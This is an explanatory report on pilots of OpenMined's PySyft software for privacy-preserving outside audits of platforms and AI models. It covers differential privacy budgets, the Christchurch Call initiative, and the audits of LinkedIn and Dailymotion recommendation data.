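# Pilots of privacy-preserving software for outside audits of social media platforms and AI models, 2022 to 2026

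## The access problem and the software proposed for it, to 2022

Companies that run social media platforms or train AI models hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave, including logs of what each user saw, the code that ranks posts, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). People outside the company who want to check a claim about these systems can rarely access any of this evidence. Since 2022, a few pilots have tested software that lets an outside researcher analyze data or a model without seeing it. The researcher writes the analysis, the company runs it, and the researcher receives only the result.

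Most of these pilots used PySyft, open-source Python software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In 2023 outside researchers used it to study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, under the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups against extremist content online. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rehearsed a confidential model test, using a public model and public questions as stand-ins. In 2026 outside evaluators put secret prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model from Google DeepMind. Participants wrote nearly all of the published accounts, and OpenMined staff contributed to many, so the accounts' judgments of how well the pilots went deserve more caution than their descriptions of the mechanics, which are probably reliable.

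### What each side wants to protect

The company that holds the data or the model (the data owner or model owner) has several reasons to refuse a request for access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) attributes this reluctance to concerns about user privacy, system security and the value of intellectual property, which it accepts as legitimate. Beers and Toner both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which gave PySyft early support. Andrew Trask's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted on behalf of OpenMined, also lists legal exposure, competitiveness, public relations and cost.

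These concerns combine in the example of a spam filter, given in OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*. If the owner publishes the filter for audit, spammers can study it and evade it. But auditors would learn little without testing it on real email, which means using the contents of private inboxes. A feed-ranking algorithm presents the same problem, because its effects show up only in records of what particular people saw and did.

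Companies raised some less clear-cut concerns in the evidence for *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. They argued that even a public list of the types of data they hold could help attackers or expose proprietary algorithms. Ofcom replied that such a list does not in itself create all these risks, and that much depends on the details. Companies also feared that researchers could misread the data and damage their reputations. Privacy software cannot remove that concern, or the related one that researchers will read the data correctly and publish unwelcome findings.

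Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University shows how hard it can be to tell a privacy objection from a wish for control. The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the advertisements Facebook showed them. According to Facebook's *research cannot be the justification for compromising peoples privacy* (2021), the company warned the team in the summer of 2020 that the tool would break its terms, sent a formal letter that October giving them 45 days to comply, and offered its own research platform as a safer and fuller source. It later shut down the project's accounts. A Princeton group, Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues, had already tried Facebook's platform. They reported in *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency* that in March 2021 Facebook told them to sign a "strictly non-negotiable" agreement first.

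Researchers can also work without the platform's help by posing as ordinary users or advertisers, but this is slow and leaves the cause of an effect uncertain. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) traces one line of such work. A 2013 study gave the first evidence that online ads reached different groups unequally. In 2019 another team attributed the skew to the platform's own algorithm, and in 2021 Imana and colleagues showed that the algorithm was discriminatory and not merely biased. The researchers spent most of their effort ruling out other explanations, such as rival advertisers bidding more for one group, or men and women using the site differently.

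Outside evaluators of AI models may also have secrets to protect. An evaluator who sends test questions through a company's ordinary service reveals them to the company, which could train its next model on them and spoil the test. Beers and Toner add that a government may need to keep some questions secret for national security, and that a private auditor may regard its questions as a business asset. But if the company gives the evaluator the model instead, it risks losing control of the weights. OpenMined writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that every earlier evaluation forced this choice on one side or the other. That is true of proprietary models, but anyone can test a model with public weights on their own machines without revealing the questions.

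### The older routes

The simplest way to give researchers access is to hand over a copy of the data or the model. Owners object because the researcher can then do anything with it, and a confidentiality agreement is very hard to enforce once the files have left. Copies also have drawbacks for the researcher. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the auditor may need a great deal of computing power and engineering time to get the system running again, and the copy may come to differ from the version that real users see.

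Data owners can keep their data on site and have researchers come to it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from June 2023, describes the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers as an example. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronics, works at a secure computer and leaves without the results. Staff then review the project, run the code and send the researcher the output. This protects the data well, but it restricts who can do research, where and when, and researchers have to follow the host's rules and use its computing resources.

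An application programming interface, or API, removes the need to travel. The company defines a set of requests that outside programs may send, and answers them automatically. This is cheap and works at scale when many people want to ask much the same question. A question the designers did not foresee needs new engineering, which the company can decline to do on grounds of cost. Ofcom also heard complaints about volume caps, high fees, incomplete data and unexplained changes to the interface.

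By 2022 platforms were also moving researchers into data clean rooms, which are controlled environments, usually online, from which nobody can export the raw data. *Introducing the Researcher Platform* (Li, Pyke and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's clean room as a way to open sensitive information to academics at scale. Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, objects that this approach is based on the assumption that researchers cannot handle such data responsibly, and that it stops them from downloading platform data in bulk and analysing it with their own tools. According to Ofcom, a European working group recommended clean rooms only for high-risk data. The group's view was that researchers who cannot see the underlying records cannot explore them or debug their code.

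The label "clean room" does not guarantee privacy either. Companies also use clean rooms to compare customer lists, and staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, warned that these commercial services often let both parties see all the data by default. Any protection comes from restrictions that someone has to configure one by one.

### Structured transparency

With all of these routes, answering one question exposes the researcher to a lot of unrelated information. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) built a general theory around this problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. By their definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. For an audit, this means that the researcher learns only the answer to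 an agreed question. Eric Drexler, then linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the name. The aim is much older. A secret ballot reveals the total but hides individual votes, and a sniffer dog can check a suitcase without anyone opening it.

Trask and colleagues attribute the access problem to copying. Anyone who receives information can reuse it, and the giver has no further technical control over it. Bundling makes this worse, because a fact can seldom be shared alone. For example, people who show a licence to prove their age at a bar also reveal their name and address, but a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. A trusted intermediary could look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact. But this creates what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, in which someone has to oversee the intermediary, and someone else has to oversee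 that overseer, and so on.

They break a solution into five parts, which they explain with a sealed letter. Applied to an outside audit, the parts come to this:

- Input privacy (the envelope): the analysis runs on data that the researcher cannot see.
- Output privacy (what the writer leaves out of the letter): nobody can work back from the result to the records behind it.
- Input verification (the signature): the researcher can check that the data are what the owner says they are.
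- Output verification (the wax seal): the researcher can check that the agreed computation, and no other, produced the result.
- Flow governance (a safe with a combination lock): nobody can change the agreed use without the consent of those entitled to a say.

Cryptographers and hardware makers had already built tools for each part, and the paper's case for optimism depends on combining them. The paper conceded that no tool can fully solve the copying problem and that general-purpose software for the job did not yet exist. It also conceded that a system could enforce its rules on information flow perfectly and still serve a bad purpose, since enforcing the rules is separate from deciding who sets them.

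### How PySyft works

Four of the paper's five authors gave OpenMined as an affiliation. OpenMined dates from 2017, and PySyft is its attempt to build the missing software. According to the UK government case study, PySyft was meant to keep raw data in the owner's environment and give every result a mathematical privacy guarantee, within a limit the owner chooses. It was also meant to let researchers work in ordinary Python with familiar data-science libraries, and to give them something realistic to practise on.

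The owner first installs a PySyft server on its own infrastructure. OpenMined originally called this a domain server and later a datasite. The owner then loads the private data onto the server, along with mock data that has the same structure. In the 2023 tutorial, the private data is a log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, an early public language model, and the mock log has the same size, columns and data types but made-up values. The researcher opens an account, reads the description of the log, downloads the mock version and writes a short program that scores the responses for toxicity, rerunning it until it works.

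The researcher then packages the program as a function bound to that one log and submits it as a request. Someone at the company reads the code, tests it on the mock data and may ask questions or request changes. If the company approves, the function runs on the real log and the server releases the output. The researcher gets the toxicity scores without reading any real prompts.

For extra safety, a company can split the server in two. OpenMined's *Response to Ofcom's Online Safety Information Guidance Consultation* describes a "high-side" server that holds the real data inside the company's firewall and a "low-side" server that outsiders use and that holds only mock data. The company's staff carry approved code from the low side to the high side and bring the results back.

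Mock data address the complaint that analysts using clean rooms cannot debug code against records they cannot see. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenMined, explain in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* that analysts need many attempts to get a program right, and that every attempt on the real data uses up some of the privacy the owner is willing to give away. Mistakes made on mock data use up none of it. An owner can make mock data from synthetic records, an old snapshot or a small sample of the real data. In the LinkedIn audit, however, the mock data were tidier than the real data and sometimes misled the researchers.

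*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a comparison from outside OpenMined of tools for joint medical research, is more reserved about PySyft. It gives the software full marks for the owner's control over access but only partial credit for its handling of analyses and results. A request is fixed once submitted, but the design has no version history, and a retrieved result is no longer linked to the request that produced it. These gaps are a weakness in an audit that others may want to check.

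The basic arrangement also offers almost no verification, so researchers have to rely on trust. OpenMined acknowledges in its tutorial that researchers who never see the data must take the owner's word that it is genuine. In a submission to Ofcom, it added that they must also trust the owner to run their code unaltered. Of the five parts of structured transparency, basic PySyft therefore supplies only input privacy and some output privacy. OpenMined planned more elaborate set-ups to supply what was missing, including secure enclaves, which are processors that hide a running program's memory from the machine's operator.

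The owner also keeps control over which queries to approve. Trask told the senators that the method replaces the decision about whether to trust a researcher with a decision about whether to answer a particular query. This is an improvement, since a company can approve a query from a person it does not know. Beers and Toner, who are enthusiastic about the method, note that owners had kept the right to refuse any question in every deployment so far, and they suggest legislation as a backstop.

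### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

Even if the data never leaves the platform, a result can reveal information about an individual. Suppose a researcher asks how many members in a log clicked on a post, and then how many members other than one named person clicked on it. Each total is harmless alone, but the difference between them shows whether that person clicked. A careful reviewer would notice this if the two queries arrived together, but might miss it if two researchers submitted them six months apart.

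Differential privacy sets a limit on such leaks that holds whatever else the recipient knows. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in the data of one person, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a published answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

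Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The chance of any particular answer stays nearly the same whether or not a given person is in the data. The factor e^ε, where ε is the Greek letter epsilon, limits how much that chance can change. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one person's presence can make an answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

The standard way to meet the definition for a numerical answer is the Laplace mechanism. The server computes the true answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The width of the peak is set by the scale, b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity of the query, the most that adding or removing one person can change the true answer. The density at a distance x from the centre is (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b). Adding or removing one person moves the centre of the noisy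 answer's distribution by at most Δ. This changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, the bound the definition requires.

Suppose a query counts the members who clicked on a post, and the true answer is 5,000. One person can change the count by 1, so Δ = 1. At ε = 0.1, the scale of the noise is 1/0.1 = 10, and its standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 14. The server might publish 4,991. The published figure has a 95 per cent chance of being within 30 of the true count, an error of at most 0.6 per cent, which hardly matters. If the true count were 20, the same noise would make the answer worthless. Trask conceded in the Senate statement that the method works poorly on platforms with very few users.

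Each answer leaks a little information, and the total privacy loss from several queries of the same data is at most the sum of their epsilons. The owner sets a ceiling on that sum, called a privacy budget. With a budget of 1, a researcher can run ten queries at ε = 0.1 each, after which the server rejects further queries. Splitting the budget across repeats of the same count gives a less accurate result than using it all on one run. The average of ten runs at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with about 1.4 for a single run at ε = 1.

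A query needs much more noise when one person can appear in the data many times. If the query counts rows in a log instead of people, and a heavy user may account for 50 rows, the noise has to be large enough to mask all 50 to hide that user's presence.

| Rows one person can add to the count | ε spent | Noise scale | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 707 |
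| 50 | 1 (the whole budget) | 50 | 71 |
| 5 (the owner discards the rest) | 0.1 | 50 | 71 |

On a true count of 5,000, a standard deviation of 707 is an error of 14 per cent, so a researcher comparing two groups could easily miss a real difference. Capping each person's rows reduces the noise but discards real activity, mostly from the heaviest users, who may be the people most relevant to a study of harmful content. The owner could instead protect single rows rather than whole people, which brings the noise scale back down to 10. For somebody with 50 rows, though, the guarantee weakens to an epsilon of 50 × 0.1 = 5. Since e^5 is about 148, that person gets little protection.

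Platforms knew these trade-offs from their own products. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes a privacy-preserving system that LinkedIn had already deployed for reporting statistics on its members' actions. However, differential privacy protects only the people in the data. An average over millions of users can be safe for each of them and still reveal to a competitor how a ranking algorithm works. The owner therefore has a reason to keep reading the researcher's code even when the software adds the noise automatically.

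### A different design from the same year

Legislators in the United States and the European Union wanted platforms to open up to approved researchers, but Imana and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody had proposed a concrete technical way to do this without exposing users or trade secrets. They proposed platform-supported auditing, which targets the relevance estimator, the part of a platform's software that predicts how much a post or advertisement will matter to a particular user.

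The auditor sends the platform a piece of trial content, such as a job advertisement, and a list of users whose sex or race the auditor already knows. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user, applies differential privacy and returns a noisy distribution of scores. The auditor then tests whether the scores differ between groups. No source code, training data or model weights leave the company. For job advertisements, with equality of opportunity as the measure of fairness, Imana and colleagues calculated that the auditor would need about four times as many users to reach the same statistical confidence as without the noise, and at most 6.34 times as many.

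PySyft lets a researcher write almost any program and has the owner review each one. Imana and colleagues instead fix the kind of question in advance, so the platform could answer without anyone reading code, but the auditor could ask a much narrower range of questions. The auditor must also have a list of people whose demographic details are known and, as with basic PySyft, must trust that the company's answers come from the system it actually runs. Imana and colleagues left the full implementation to future work, which would need a platform willing to take part.

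## The Christchurch Call initiative and its partners, 2022 to 2023

The first platforms to let outside researchers query their recommendation data through PySyft did so under the Christchurch Call, an agreement made after a terrorist attack. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later concluded that material he found online had helped to radicalise him, according to *OpenMined*, the case study on the UK government's website. On 15 May 2019 Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led governments and technology companies in adopting the Call. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes it in *Christchurch Call* as a series of voluntary commitments by governments, technology companies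 and civil society groups that aim to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online.

In one of these commitments, members promised to review any algorithms that might drive users towards extremist content or amplify it, and to make changes where needed. Outsiders could not study these effects without the platforms' data, and the members' talks on access ran into the usual concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets. At the Call's summit in September 2022, more than three years after its adoption, several speakers still complained of a "lack of traction" on the algorithm commitments and said that third parties lacked the data to audit the systems, according to *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*, a report by InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet domain.

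A project under the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had been working on the same problem. Its report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), dates from soon after the 2022 summit, though the OECD posted it on its website later. The project team had concluded that the best methods for studying how a recommendation system affects users were those companies used internally, which outsiders could not apply. The team proposed a fact-finding study in which companies would use those methods to answer public-interest questions about extremist content. It then spent a year discussing a pilot with several companies, often with governments as mediators, and the report describes the scheme announced at the summit as the result.

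### The partners and the money

Ardern announced that scheme, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in New York on 20 September 2022. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft were the partners, and OpenMined was to build the software. According to the launch statement, reproduced in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), the underlying question was what role online activity plays in radicalisation and how extremist content spreads across platforms. The partners promised only tools that would let independent researchers try to answer it, on several platforms at once and at a lower cost than existing secure-access programmes. Governments would receive the findings but would never need access to user data.

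The plan allowed about nine months and US$1.5 million, with three milestones. OpenMined would build the software and then show that it worked on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), after which trusted partners would test it on real datasets. Besides remote execution and differential privacy, the plan included two techniques suited to studies that span several companies. Federated learning trains a model across several sites without pooling their data, and secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its input secret.

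| Partner | Money | Other contribution announced at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | NZ$917,000 requested from Cabinet | Setting up the initiative and coordinating with the Call's members |
| Microsoft | US$500,000 pledged | Exploring a test on a second platform |
| United States | No sum in the launch statement | Support in developing the results for all the Call's members |
| Twitter | No sum in the launch statement | A proof of concept, using data from its own research |

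The public documents differ on who funded the partnership. In a 2022 Cabinet paper, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked ministers to draw the NZ$917,000 from a fund for emerging priorities, and described the partnership as jointly funded with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft. Reuters, in *NZ's Ardern says Christchurch Call anti-online hate project gets new tech investments* (2022), also reported that all four would invest an undisclosed sum. But the launch statement and RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) mention financial contributions only from New Zealand and Microsoft. New Zealand's share, worth roughly US$550,000 at the time, and the pledge in Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) add up to a little over US$1 million. The other US$450,000 or so may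 have come from the remaining partners in cash or staff time.

The partners did not include the companies with the most relevant data. As Rawhiti-Connell noted in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, Meta, Google and TikTok were all absent, and Meta owns the service on which the gunman had streamed his attack. According to VOX-Pol's *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, the Call's civil society advisers welcomed the initiative but asked how findings would lead to better policy and safer users. They also pointed out that there was no agreed standard definition of terrorist or violent extremist content. This complicates an audit because a researcher has to label the content before measuring how far an algorithm amplifies it.

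### The collaboration with Twitter

Twitter was the only one of the two companies with a project already under way at the launch. In October 2021 it had published an internal study of whether its algorithm amplified political content. Its researchers analysed millions of tweets by elected officials in seven countries, and hundreds of millions of tweets linking to news articles. They compared the algorithmic timeline with the older one, which showed tweets from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified the officials' tweets, and favoured accounts on the political right over those on the left in every country but Germany.

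The study did not explain why. Twitter's machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, known as META (no relation to Facebook's parent company), wanted outsiders to help find out whether the algorithm's design or users' behaviour was responsible. It could share only aggregate figures, because the underlying records showed how individuals used the service. On 20 January 2022 Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined to get around this limit. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* described the first milestone as a way for outsiders to replicate the findings on a synthetic dataset. Twitter said only that it "hoped" to open the real data afterwards, under the same protections. OpenMined was also cautious and called the partnership a test of its thesis.

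A replication was a sensible first trial for unproven software because Twitter already knew the answer, and a wrong result would have exposed a fault in the system.

*The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (United Nations, 2023) gives the fullest technical description. The researcher received a pointer to a dataset on the PySyft server and could apply ordinary numerical operations to it, but could not see any values along the way. The researcher then requested the result, and the server added noise to it and deducted the request from the privacy budget. The largest synthetic dataset had about a billion rows.

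OpenMined designed this version for what it called an adversarial setting, in which the analyst was a possible attacker and the system itself enforced the limit. In most uses of differential privacy, a trusted analyst sees the raw data and decides how much noise to add before publishing. The guide mentions no review of each request by Twitter's staff, a step that became central to later PySyft projects.

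The system also kept a separate privacy budget for every person in the data. For each query, conventional accounting deducts the same amount from everyone's budget, based on the most that any one person could contribute. For example, if a count allows up to 50 rows per person and adds Laplace noise of scale 500, the worst-case privacy loss is 50/500, or an epsilon of 0.1. A person with a single row loses only 1/500, or 0.002, and individual accounting deducts only that amount. Most people's budgets then last much longer, so researchers can ask more questions.

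The United Nations guide lists as lessons learned that such a system can track millions of individual budgets and that researchers can get results from data they never see, but it gives little evidence for this. It contains no replicated figures to compare with Twitter's own, and it says the partnership "would be the first to attempt" a large demonstration of this kind. It lists the project's status as "Ongoing Proof of Concept", with real data planned for the next phase. The guide is also not a wholly independent source, because Trask, OpenMined's director, co-wrote its chapter on methods.

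The launch statement of September 2022 gave Twitter's META team a larger role. By the end of the first phase, trusted partners were to have secure access to the data behind the amplification study and replicate its findings. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October, five weeks after the launch. The Conversation reported in *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover has disrupted the Christchurch Call* that one of his first actions was to fire Vijaya Gadde, the legal chief who had spoken for Twitter in the launch statement, along with people from the META team. Gizmodo found posts by around half a dozen team members who had lost their jobs, including the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury. Former staff said the whole team had gone. Asked about the new owner in The Spinoff's *'Unknown territory'*, Ardern called Twitter a constructive partner "to date".

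Later accounts disagree about whether Twitter nevertheless completed its part. Trask told US senators on 21 November 2023 that OpenMined had worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X (formerly Twitter) to deploy its system on their production recommendation systems and open them to outside researchers. Beers and Toner describe the first phase as a collaboration with Dailymotion, with "similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn". But the UK government case study, OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* and Wagh and colleagues all report deployments at two platforms, Dailymotion and LinkedIn. OpenMined calls the Twitter partnership "ongoing" in *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*, an undated post about the UN guide.

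The count of two is more convincing, because the accounts that give it also describe the researchers, the data and the results. Trask mentions Twitter only in passing, as do Beers and Toner, and neither source reports a finding from it. The evidence supports a real collaboration that began in January 2022 and got as far as work on synthetic data, but not a completed audit of real Twitter data. The most likely reason the project went no further is the loss of the team that ran it.

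### The first phase at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

It is fairly clear that LinkedIn joined the initiative through its owner, Microsoft. At the launch, Microsoft said it was exploring a test on a platform other than Twitter. In its own announcement that day, it discussed LinkedIn's feed as one of the recommendation systems it was making more transparent. How Dailymotion joined is less clear. It was not a launch partner, although the launch statement invited other online services to join in later phases. It may have helped that Dailymotion is French, since France leads the Call with New Zealand.

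The change of platforms weakened the test. The studies on LinkedIn and Dailymotion were new, so there was probably no published result to check the software's output against.

The software for this phase was also more modest than the plan. According to the UK government case study, OpenMined built tools for synthetic data, remote execution, project management, and both manual and automatic differential privacy. The manual form was for companies new to the technology that wanted to get used to it, and the automatic form suited larger numbers of queries. The researchers used an existing open-source library, OpenDP, for the differential privacy. The case study does not list federated learning or secure multi-party computation, the techniques for joint studies across companies, among the tools built. It also does not mention the separate budgets for each person that OpenMined had designed for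 Twitter.

Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies and received results. According to the case study, PySyft was still under active development and not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's assistance. A company repeating the exercise would therefore have needed OpenMined's staff as well as its code.

The first phase was planned to last nine months but ended on 11 November 2023, nearly fourteen months after the launch. The Call's leaders had met in Paris the day before, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2023). The initiative's technical report followed in October 2024.

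### How far the pilot was from the question of radicalisation

Microsoft had called the pilot a "proof of function". In the first phase, the partners wanted to learn whether outsiders could study a platform's real data through the software, and whether the arrangement would meet the platform's legal and policy requirements. Success would justify more testing and eventually a system that many researchers could use.

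In a 2023 session proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, *The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*, a New Zealand official still described the goal as understanding the "risk of radicalisation to violence" and whether efforts to draw people away from extremism worked. The first-phase studies all examined subjects other than extremist material: how LinkedIn distributed job posts across industries, how Dailymotion's algorithms treated sexually suggestive videos, and how evenly each platform spread recommendations among its content or users.

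Easier subjects made sense for a first trial, since a company is more likely to approve a question about job posts than one about terrorism. But a study of radicalisation would also need different data. The researchers worked with logs of what the two platforms had shown users and how users had interacted with it. To find out whether recommendations had changed anyone's views, they would have had to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who saw something else. They would probably also have needed evidence from outside the platform, because someone may watch a video on one service and join a group on another. The technical report left both tasks for later phases, which it suggested should track content across platforms and add other sources of data on real-world effects.

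## The audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2023

The four researchers ran their queries on about 80 million records, 70 million from LinkedIn and 10 million from Dailymotion. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia described the results in the initiative's technical report of October 2024. Wagh and colleagues presented them again in 2025 as the first demonstration of a broader system called Private Map-Secure Reduce. In that system, many data holders each run an agreed program on their own records, and other computers combine the answers without seeing any individual answer.

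The audits used little of this design. Each platform answered separately, and a single coordinating computer handled the results, because the other safeguards seemed sufficient without extra cryptography. Beers and Toner describe this as OpenMined's simplest arrangement. The audits therefore provide evidence about basic PySyft but little about the more ambitious system.

The accounts leave some doubt about how independent the researchers were. The four people who wrote the technical report also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which lists them under OpenMined. They may also have been the four researchers, since the number matches and Wagh and colleagues write "we" when they describe the researchers' trouble with LinkedIn's data. If so, the auditors came from outside the platforms but had ties, at least by 2025, to the organisation whose software they were testing.

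### How the researchers worked

Three of the researchers were in the United States and one was in Britain, and none had to visit either company. According to the UK government's case study, *OpenMined*, the first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms so that the others could build their projects on them. This was a sensible first step, because someone who has never seen a dataset needs to know roughly how many records it holds and how the values are spread before choosing a statistical method.

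At Dailymotion, the later steps followed PySyft's usual routine, in which researchers work with mock data and submit code for the company to review. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers proposed to study how a video's suggestiveness related to how much Dailymotion's algorithms amplified it, and explained exactly how their code would answer the question.

Beers and Toner say this procedure avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. OpenMined says it also freed the researchers from legal liability. Both platforms had also taken the ordinary precaution of anonymising the records, so the software was a second layer of protection.

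### LinkedIn's data and its privacy budget

Each of LinkedIn's roughly 70 million rows recorded the post that the company's ranking system had put at the top of one user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, the project behind the researchers' privacy library. The rows concerned public posts and, according to Wagh and colleagues, covered 18 industry categories. Such a log omits the posts further down the feed and those the system considered but did not select, so a researcher cannot use it alone to work out why a post ranked first.

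LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets, and the software enforced them automatically. Neither OpenDP nor Wagh and colleagues give a value for epsilon, the measure of privacy loss. Without it, an outsider cannot judge how strong the protection was, since their descriptions would fit an epsilon of 0.1 or 50.

The noise probably had little effect on the broad comparisons. If 70 million rows were spread evenly over 18 industries, each industry would have about 3.9 million. If LinkedIn had also capped each user at 100 rows and allowed an epsilon of 0.1 for the whole set of industry counts, the noise on each count would have a scale of 100/0.1 = 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is less than 0.04 per cent of the count. Noise would matter much more for a narrow question, such as how one small industry's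 posts fared with users of one level of education.

### LinkedIn's earlier privacy budgets

LinkedIn had used such methods on its own products for several years. *PriPeARL*, its 2018 system for reporting on advertisements, protected individual events but not a member's activity as a whole. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) describes the privacy protections the company applied to employment statistics it released for governments and workers.

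The closest precedent for the audit was a service that showed marketers which articles and topics LinkedIn's members were engaging with. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) explains how the service protected members' whole records and kept a privacy budget for each analyst. Before running a query, the system estimated how much of the budget it would use and refused it if the analyst had too little left. Afterwards, the system deducted the amount used by the results it actually returned. The budget refilled once a month because the service kept data for only 30 days.

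Rogers and colleagues, all at LinkedIn, chose the settings by considering specific attacks. In one, an analyst asks for the same count every day for a month and averages the 30 noisy answers. If the average falls within half a unit of the true count, rounding it reveals the count. The team settled on a privacy parameter of 0.15 for each step of a query, which for a simple count means Laplace noise with a scale of 2/0.15, or about 13. With this noise, the attack has roughly an 11 per cent chance of working, provided the data stay the same all month. Asking more than once a day would not help the analyst, because the system gave the same noisy answer to the same query all day.

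Rogers and colleagues based the size of the monthly budget on a second possible attack, in which an analyst requests two ranked lists that differ by one person and looks for items on which the noise happened to be tiny both times. They calculated the list length at which they would expect about one such item, and derived a budget of 3,000 units from it. Each item returned with its count used about two units. They checked this limit against real use and found that more than 93 per cent of analysts would have been unaffected.

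These settings add up to a monthly epsilon of 34.9, with a very small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Since e^34.9 is about 1.4 × 10^15, the formal guarantee allows one person's data to make an answer more than a quadrillion times as likely. Rogers and colleagues concede that the strong protection "stops being very meaningful" once epsilon is larger than about 1. They argue that a single threshold is too crude a test of a system with other safeguards, and they calculate a similar monthly total of 79.2 for Google's reports on people's movements. Their defence is reasonable for the attacks they analysed, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of, and protection against those is the main attraction of differential privacy.

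The audit may have used quite different values, because it ran on OpenDP rather than LinkedIn's own privacy library, and four researchers needed far fewer answers than advertisers did. The earlier system shows that LinkedIn's staff knew how to set and enforce a budget before the Christchurch Call project reached them, which was true of few companies in 2023. It also shows that a system can run "under a privacy budget" and still have a very loose limit.

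For the marketing service, Rogers and colleagues gave each analyst a separate privacy budget, assuming that analysts would not pool their results. The audit researchers did pool theirs, since the later projects built on the first researcher's statistics. If LinkedIn gave each of the four researchers a separate budget, a member's possible privacy loss was the sum of all four budgets.

### Industries and job advertisements on LinkedIn

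For their main LinkedIn result, Wagh and colleagues compared each industry's share of posts with its share of US employment, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data. An industry with 4 per cent of jobs and 10 per cent of posts, for example, would have a ratio of 2.5. They report ratios between two and three for technology, finance and law. Service industries, government and manual work were underrepresented by similar factors.

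This result is unsurprising, because LinkedIn attracts office workers, who have more reason to keep a professional profile than cleaners or bricklayers do. It is mildly reassuring about the software, since a badly garbled query would probably not have produced such a familiar pattern.

The comparison with US employment is much weaker evidence about LinkedIn's algorithm, because it cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the make-up of the membership. Wagh and colleagues first describe the pattern as a skew in who takes part in the platform, which is fair, but then say it confirms that their system can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". If technology workers wrote 10 per cent of all posts and filled 10 per cent of the top places, the algorithm would not have raised their share, yet that share would still be 2.5 times their share of US employment. A test of the algorithm would compare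 the posts it put first with all the posts available to it, or with those a different algorithm put first. The US baseline would be even more misleading if the log covered members in other countries, and Wagh and colleagues do not say whether it did.

The published descriptions don't make clear what the researchers counted. The chart in the 2025 paper shows the percentage of LinkedIn posts in each industry, and the text around it refers to participation and viewing activity. OpenMined says the analysis examined how LinkedIn's algorithms distribute job postings across industries. These may all describe the same count, but the measures can differ, because an industry can advertise many jobs and still have few members who post or read.

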